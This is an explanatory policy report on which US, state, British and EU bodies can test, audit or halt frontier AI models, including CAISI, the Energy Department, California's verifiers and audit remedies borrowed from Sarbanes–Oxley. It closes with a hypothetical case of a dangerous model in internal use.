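| | Laboratory's own model | Company's model on a laboratory machine | Company's model under nuclear testing |
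|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides how to train it?** | The laboratory, under the department's direction | The company | The company |
| **Whose rules govern access to secrets?** | The government's | The government's | The government's |
| **Who can stop the laboratory's work with it?** | The department | The department, or the company if the agreement allows | Either side |
| **Who decides on public release?** | The department and the laboratory | The company | The company |

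If the testers found that a model could give real help with a nuclear bomb, they could not block its release themselves. The Justice Department might be able to, because the Atomic Energy Act lets it ask a court to stop people from disclosing nuclear secrets. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. It's unclear whether a court would treat the release of an AI model the same way, and the Act would not apply to a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

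### Governing research through grants

The federal government pays for much of the research at university laboratories, though it does not own them. President Trump used this funding to restrict dangerous biological research in Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025. The order concerns "gain-of-function" research that makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread.

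The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directs agencies to put enforcement terms in every life-science grant and contract. Recipients must agree that following the rules is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a recipient that knowingly lies to get federal money owe three times the government's loss. An institution that breaks the rules can also lose its current funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

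The order called for a new policy within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. That month the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed and that there were signs the government was still funding risky virus research. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had been ready to follow an earlier policy, which was due to take effect the day after Trump signed his order. Trump had told agencies to suspend the most dangerous research until the new policy was ready, but researchers went more than a year without permanent rules.

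Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the review works like this:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposed work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the work, a single national panel reviews it and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
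4. Agencies may not fund work that meets the definition of dangerous research. They may fund work that the panel thinks will stay outside it, on agreed conditions.
5. The panel can audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which scientists said there was no such risk.

The policy covers researchers at contractor-run national laboratories as well as universities. An institution that receives federal life-science money must also report dangerous work paid for by someone else. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing may hurt their chances of getting funds later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute.

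The White House's new high-risk life sciences policy is less strict about AI. It does not prohibit designing a dangerous virus on a computer unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but it does apply if researchers then propose to make the virus. The White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that Altman and Amodei had recently joined a call for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such a law would also cover buyers and sellers who never apply for a federal grant.

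### A similar condition for AI

If a president ordered agencies to attach a comparable condition to AI grants, recipients would need an independent panel's approval before training a model that was likely to help someone make a biological weapon.

| Who wants to train the model | Does the condition apply? |
|---|---|
| National laboratory | Yes, once the department adds it to the operating contract |
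| University with a federal AI grant | Yes, and to its privately funded models too if the grant terms cover the whole institution |
| Company with a Genesis award | Yes, but it can turn down the award |
| Frontier developer without federal grants | No |

The condition would most affect researchers who depend on public money and least affect the developers of the most capable models. A company with a $2 million grant would sensibly give it up if compliance cost $5 million. The Genesis Mission's corporate partners have promised the mission $2.5 billion in support, so the threat of losing grants would not worry them much, though losing access to government data or contracts might.

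The condition would also have a weaker legal basis than the biology policy. Congress passed a law in 2022 telling the White House to review and update its policies on dangerous pathogen research, and Trump's order cites that law. Without a comparable statute for AI, a university could argue, as "sanctuary" cities successfully did in 2018, that the president was adding a condition Congress had not authorised.

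Researchers would also find the danger harder to predict. A biologist usually knows before starting an experiment whether it is meant to make a virus spread more easily, but a computer scientist may have to train a model to find out what it can do. An AI condition would therefore need either a computing threshold, like the one in Biden's order, or a second review after training.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

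The Energy Department has a history of promoting and regulating a technology at the same time. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories. A 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the commission found it difficult to protect the public without holding back a young industry, and its regulation soon attracted controversy.

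The conflict was clearest in a dispute over emergency cooling, the system meant to keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal water supply. At public hearings in 1972, experts from the commission's own national laboratories questioned whether its safety rules were good enough. The commission had the technical knowledge it needed, but critics doubted that it would act on warnings that might slow the growth of nuclear power.

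President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the Atomic Energy Commission, on 11 October 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted the law to bring scattered energy research together and strengthen the regulation of nuclear power. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of commercial reactors, and a separate research agency took over the laboratories. About 6,300 of the old commission's employees went to the research agency and fewer than 2,000 to the NRC. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

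The split gave the NRC a clear duty but did not guarantee good regulation. The accident at Three Mile Island happened only four years later. The split also did little for safety inside the national laboratories, because the Energy Department continued to oversee most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor safety at the weapons sites. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer but can reject.

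The same department now both promotes and approves some reactors again. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve certain privately built test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, and aimed to have at least three working by 4 July 2026. Supporters can point out that the NRC is often slow and that the department understands experimental reactors. But the public deadline gives the department an obvious reason to review them leniently.

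The Genesis Mission has the same difficulty, because the Energy Secretary has to build the platform, report on its successes and decide which risks deserve attention. He can stop a laboratory's AI work, and his staff may be the only people with the clearances needed to understand it. They will also know that stopping it could delay a project the president has compared to the Manhattan Project.

One department can reasonably build AI and carry out the first safety checks, as long as someone else can examine the results. The 1988 board is a better model for this than the NRC, because the laboratories' AI work is partly secret and changes too quickly to license every step. Congress could create a small board with cleared experts and access to the laboratories' models, and require the Secretary to answer its warnings within a fixed time. A president could set up something similar by executive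 order, but that president or a successor could abolish it if its reports were unwelcome.

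## Which institutions can oversee corporate labs

A small board of experts might be enough to check AI work at the national laboratories, because the Energy Secretary can already stop that work. Nobody in the US government has the same power over a corporate lab. Several bodies have some of what is needed to oversee corporate labs, and Congress could strengthen one of them, create a new agency or license private inspectors.

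### Six criteria

1. **Technical skill.** Officials who can't run their own tests have to trust the company's. AI agents are also harder to test than chatbots. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who only checks that it booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made on the way.
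2. **Access to models before release.** An overseer that first sees a model at its launch is too late to deal with risky internal use or the theft of unreleased weights.
3. **Legal power to order a change.** Without this, an overseer that finds a danger can only ask the company to deal with it.
4. **Independence from industry and from politics.** An official who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on it. One whom the president can dismiss may go easy on his allies and be hard on his critics.
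5. **Ability to handle secrets.** Testers may see model weights, unrepaired software flaws and classified knowledge about weapons. A leak could cause the harm they are trying to prevent.
6. **Stable funding.** A team of experts takes years to build, and politicians or companies can weaken it quickly by cutting its money.

Some of these criteria conflict. Many of the most skilled people come from the labs, which makes independence harder, and outsiders can't easily judge a body that keeps its findings secret.

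### CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has strong technical skills and good access to models. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part.

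CAISI also works with private companies. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships provide expertise that a small office lacks, but they can also create conflicts of interest. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a frontier developer has a large stake in a company that writes tests for the government.

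Developers don't have to give CAISI their models, and officials don't have to act on its test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Transformer's main funder also funds AI safety work, so the outlet may be sympathetic to a stronger CAISI, but it based this account partly on other news reports.

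CAISI's political independence is weak. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now also runs CAISI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

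In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press found that staff were already reporting to the White House informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think CAISI could gain influence and money. Both could happen, because an office near the president is more likely to get his attention and to learn which results he would not welcome.

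CAISI needs more money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises the total to about $15 million a year. New York has budgeted slightly more than Congress gives CAISI just to implement the RAISE Act. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI needed more resources because the experts it wants can easily earn more in the private sector.

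Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thinks CAISI's work will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum, partly because nobody could yet know the right figure. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. However, it would largely confirm the work CAISI already does and would not require developers to hand over their models.

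### The National Security Agency and the Energy Department

The National Security Agency (NSA) has more hacking expertise than any other government body and far more money than CAISI, though its budget is classified. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. But the agency sees a model early only if the developer agrees, and it can't stop a release. It also has less reason to know about viruses or chemical weapons than about software.

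The NSA is fairly independent of the AI industry but not of the government's other interests. It belongs to the Defense Department, which has spent most of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic. It also uses unrepaired software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so it could be tempted to keep quiet about the flaws a new model finds. The agency reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It can also lose dangerous information despite its secrecy. Hackers published its tool for exploiting the Windows flaw in 2017, and a month later other attackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

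The Energy Department has nuclear expertise, large computers and thousands of people with security clearances. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that it run a compulsory testing programme for advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released a model without taking part. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department. They worry that Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety.

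A move to the Energy Department would not remove that conflict. The department is building its own AI platform under the Genesis Mission with AI companies as partners, so it would be testing the products of companies it depends on. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar problem.

### The White House task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

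Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and had 120 days to finish its work. If the 120 days are counted from that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research that people could misuse, and the control of models.

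The charter leaves the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Officials will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways for the government to respond better under its existing powers. The group's work could continue after 120 days or pass to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. Baker Botts note that the group will also consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

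The group has no inspectors or legal powers, but its members run agencies that have them. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, for example, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI investigations. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open a case or bring charges, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force can help after a crime, but it does little to find a dangerous model beforehand.

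Independence is the group's weakest point. David Sacks, a technology investor who has argued against tighter oversight, takes part as an outside adviser and co-chairs the council writing its risk report. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes one camp, including Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that encourages some oversight, and another that fears a slowdown. A mixture of views could improve the advice, but all the members know the president wants nothing to hold back innovation.

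Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, told Curi that regulation might be divided among several agencies. Banking regulators would oversee AI in banks, and energy regulators would oversee AI in power stations. These agencies know their industries well, but there might be no agency responsible for a dangerous model inside the company that developed it.

### State offices and California's verifiers

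State officials already receive some reports about internal use and, unlike CAISI, have a legal right to them. But the reports are written summaries, and officials can't demand the model itself. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York is building a more specialised office and will charge developers for it, which should protect it from some budget cuts. The president can't dismiss state officials, but Congress could take away much of their work by overriding state laws.

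California has also begun to organise private inspectors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in late summer 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, the state will recognise private bodies called "independent verification organizations" as experts in assessing AI risks.

The final law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to establish how these verifiers will be selected and regulated. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency holds working groups to identify standards, reports their findings to the legislature and designates verifiers, which then report every year. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.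 Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and a verifier that finds a danger has no power to stop the developer.

Lawmakers considered much stronger versions. Under one early draft, the state Attorney General would have licensed private regulators for three years at a time. These regulators could have certified a model as safe and later withdrawn the certificate. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

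That presumption would have given developers a good reason to volunteer, but it could also have protected a careless company that a lax certifier had approved. A later draft replaced the scheme with a state commission. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and another for companies that went well beyond it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, as the source of the bill. The final law includes neither the commission nor the legal protection.

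SB 813 may matter most outside California. Illinois's compulsory audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline. If California finishes in time, a developer could meet the Illinois requirement by using a verifier that California has recognised.

### The British institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but, like CAISI, can't block them. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press, which leaves out the loan, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on AISI.

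AISI's extra funding seems to make it more effective. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison is rough, because CAISI may have told the companies about flaws that they did not publish. AISI also has good connections within the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

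AISI is good evidence that a government can learn a lot about American models without a licensing law. But developers can refuse to cooperate, and the institute has little to offer them except useful findings and goodwill. A company under heavy commercial pressure might decide it needs neither.

The EU AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks, because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Up to 60 independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. The office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many worked on research funding, innovation and other policy. The Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, and either role could make it reluctant to punish an American developer.

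### How the bodies compare

| Body | Technical skill | Access before release | Power to order a change | Independence | Handling secrets | Stable funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | Strong: more than 40 evaluations | Partial: only by agreement | None | Weak: the White House removed its director and stopped its reports | Strong: can test on classified systems | Weak: $10 million a year and no statute |
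| **NSA** | Strong on hacking, less so on biology | Partial: only if the developer offers | None over developers | Partial: separate from industry, but part of the Pentagon | Strong, despite the 2017 leak | Strong: large classified budget |
| **Energy Department** | Strong on nuclear weapons and computing | Partial: only by agreement | Very limited: can seek a court order over nuclear secrets | Weak: AI companies are its partners | Strong: cleared staff and classified computers | Partial: Congress refused extra money for AI |
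| **White House task force** | Partial: borrows experts from agencies | None of its own | None of its own | Weak: answers to the president and his chief of staff | Strong: led by the intelligence director | Weak: set up for 120 days |
| **State offices** | Partial: New York is building a team | Weak: summaries, not models | Weak: penalties after a breach | Partial: outside the president's control | Partial: confidential reports, but few cleared staff | Partial: New York can charge developers |
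| **Private verifiers in California** | Varies by firm; standards still to come | Partial: the developer decides | None | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Partial: depends on contracts and clearances | Partial: depends on winning clients |
| **UK AISI** | Strong: found flaws in leading American models | Partial: only by agreement | None | Partial: part of a government department | Strong: close to the intelligence services | Partial: well funded, but no statute |
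| **EU AI Office** | Partial: few specialists for a wide remit | Partial: can demand access, mainly for models on the EU market | Strong: fines, restrictions and recalls | Partial: the Commission also promotes AI | Partial: legal duty of confidentiality, but no intelligence role | Strong: permanent EU body |

The marks are judgements, and readers will rank the bodies differently depending on whether they care more about secrecy or public accountability. But the American bodies that understand frontier models best can't order a developer to change one. Commerce's export officials can restrict access to a model, as they did with Fable 5, but they don't specialise in testing AI.

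### Four ways to fill the gap

#### Licensing by an agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI projects and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Such an agency could require developers to apply for a licence before training or releasing a model. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, so it would gain nothing by leaving out a test.

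Kupor objects that rigid rules would quickly go out of date. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but Congress could set the duty in law and let the agency update the tests.

A harder objection is that nobody has a reliable test of whether a frontier model is safe, so the agency would have to approve or refuse models without good evidence. Officials also tend to get more blame for an accident than for a useful product that never appears. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. Weak demand explains much of that gap, but an AI industry that releases models every few months could not survive even a small fraction of the delay.

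A new agency would also need protection from politicians. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the central bank so that the bureau would not have to ask for money every year, then cut the limit on that funding by nearly half in 2025. That year Trump also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, although the statute allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Fixed terms and separate funding can help, but they don't protect an agency from a determined president and Congress.

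#### Regulating the company

In 2025 Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law focus on large AI companies instead of individual models. Officials would supervise any company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research, examining its security, its internal use of AI and how it made decisions about risk. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this approach by using spending and revenue to decide which companies need a verifier.

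Supervising the company would close much of the gap in coverage of internal use, because officials would not have to wait for a model's release. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank rather than approve each loan. However, a spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, so lawmakers might still need a separate rule for models with particular capabilities.

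Even with access to a company, officials may not act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems.

#### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation:

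1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. Every developer must choose and pay one of them, and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that does badly.

Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those at the labs, which would help with the recruitment problem Kratsios described. They could also update their methods without waiting for Congress. Competition might reward the regulator that found the cheapest way to make a model safe.

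It might equally reward the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage investments paid rating agencies to grade them and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave their highest rating to many investments that later collapsed.

The fourth step is especially difficult for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1% chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years (0.999¹⁰), and the lenient one still has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). The government could learn very little from a clean record about which regulator was strict. It would have to study near misses and inspect the regulators' work, and it would need its own experts to do so.

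#### Compulsory audit

Auditors would have less power than a private regulator. They would check a developer against a standard and report their findings, and someone else would decide how to respond. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Her institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals in Congress.

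The audits would need good standards and real access. Companies can currently limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, adds that the audits need the expertise of both technical evaluators, who know how a model might behave or how someone might attack it, and traditional auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai also warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers.

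Kupor and other officials think the Accord's audits and reports to company boards could work nearly as well as government oversight, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. But that law protects investors, and a company that accurately disclosed a danger and then carried on would not have misled them, even though it could still harm the public.

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asks what government testing is for if companies also hire private evaluators. Officials could concentrate on work that private firms can't do, such as tests that require classified knowledge, and repeat a sample of private tests to check the results.

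### Capture and the auditor's fee

An agency can come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the company for information, admire its engineers or hope to work there. The Federal Aviation Administration had legal power over Boeing but let the company's employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

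The same conditions exist in AI oversight. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, and Kupor came to government from venture capital. That experience makes them better informed and does not prove bias. Congress could reduce the risk by making officials wait before taking jobs at labs they have tested, and by requiring agencies to publish their methods and reasons. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of this importance should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Agencies could still keep dangerous technical details secret.

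Private auditors face a more direct conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001, after years of false accounting.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Its main remedies could apply to AI audits too:

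- **No consulting for an audit client.** An accounting firm may not provide services such as bookkeeping or designing financial systems to a company it audits. An AI auditor would likewise be unable to check safeguards that it had helped to build.
- **A different person hires the auditor.** Independent directors choose and supervise the accounting firm. The Accord gives its board committee the auditor's reports but doesn't say who picks the auditor.
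- **Rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, so that a long friendship doesn't affect the result.
- **A waiting period.** A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit in the previous year.
- **Inspection of the auditors.** A public board inspects accounting firms and can fine or ban them. It is paid for mainly by fees on listed companies, which helps with stable funding.

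These remedies reduced the conflict without removing it, because the company still pays its auditor. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests that auditors still need to be inspected.

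An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

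A government could do the same with AI by collecting fees from developers and choosing their auditors. A model's danger is harder to measure than pollution, so repeat tests would be less conclusive. There may also be too few qualified firms to assign them at random, and developers would worry about showing their secrets to a firm that worked for a rival. But paying auditors from a central fund would not require many firms, and it would remove the developer's power to reward a favorable report.

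### A dangerous model in internal use

Suppose that in March 2027 a large American developer is using a new model for its own research and plans to release it in September. The company has signed the Accord, and it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its biologists discover that the model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the model is still under control.

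The biologists and their managers would know first. The Accord's internal team should report the finding to the board committee, though the Accord sets no deadline. CAISI and the British institute would know if the company told them or had already given them the model. The NSA would probably have no formal role, since Executive Order 14409 measures hacking skill. The EU AI Office would expect the company's report on the model to describe the danger, but the company could wait until shortly before a European launch to submit it.

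California and New York would learn of the discovery through a confidential summary of the company's risk assessment, perhaps three months later. It would not count as a critical safety incident on its own, so the shorter reporting deadlines would not apply. A member of the safety staff could warn California's Attorney General sooner, and SB 53 would protect them from punishment if the danger was specific and substantial.

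The chief executive or the board could halt all use of the model that day. No federal official has a clear power to do the same. Commerce could require a licence before foreign employees used the model, as it did with Anthropic, but American employees could keep using it. State attorneys general could seek penalties if the company had broken its own safety framework. They might also ask a court to stop the work as a public nuisance, but such a case would be difficult to win before the model had harmed anyone. The European Commission could block the September release in Europe, but its power over the model's internal use in California would be doubtful at best.

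The company could challenge a Commerce order in court, though only on the limited grounds that export law allows. It could challenge a European decision in the EU's courts. If the FRONTIER Act were in force, a very large developer's verifier would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could then suspend internal use, and a federal court could review a final order. The lawyers would probably argue about whether the risk was "imminent", because the model could help cause a catastrophe but nobody would yet have tried to use it that way.

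Under the present rules, the directors could also decide to keep using the model with extra precautions. That might be reasonable if only a few trusted employees had access and their work was making the model safer. But no outsider would have to approve the decision, and the first officials entitled to hear about it might not be told until June.
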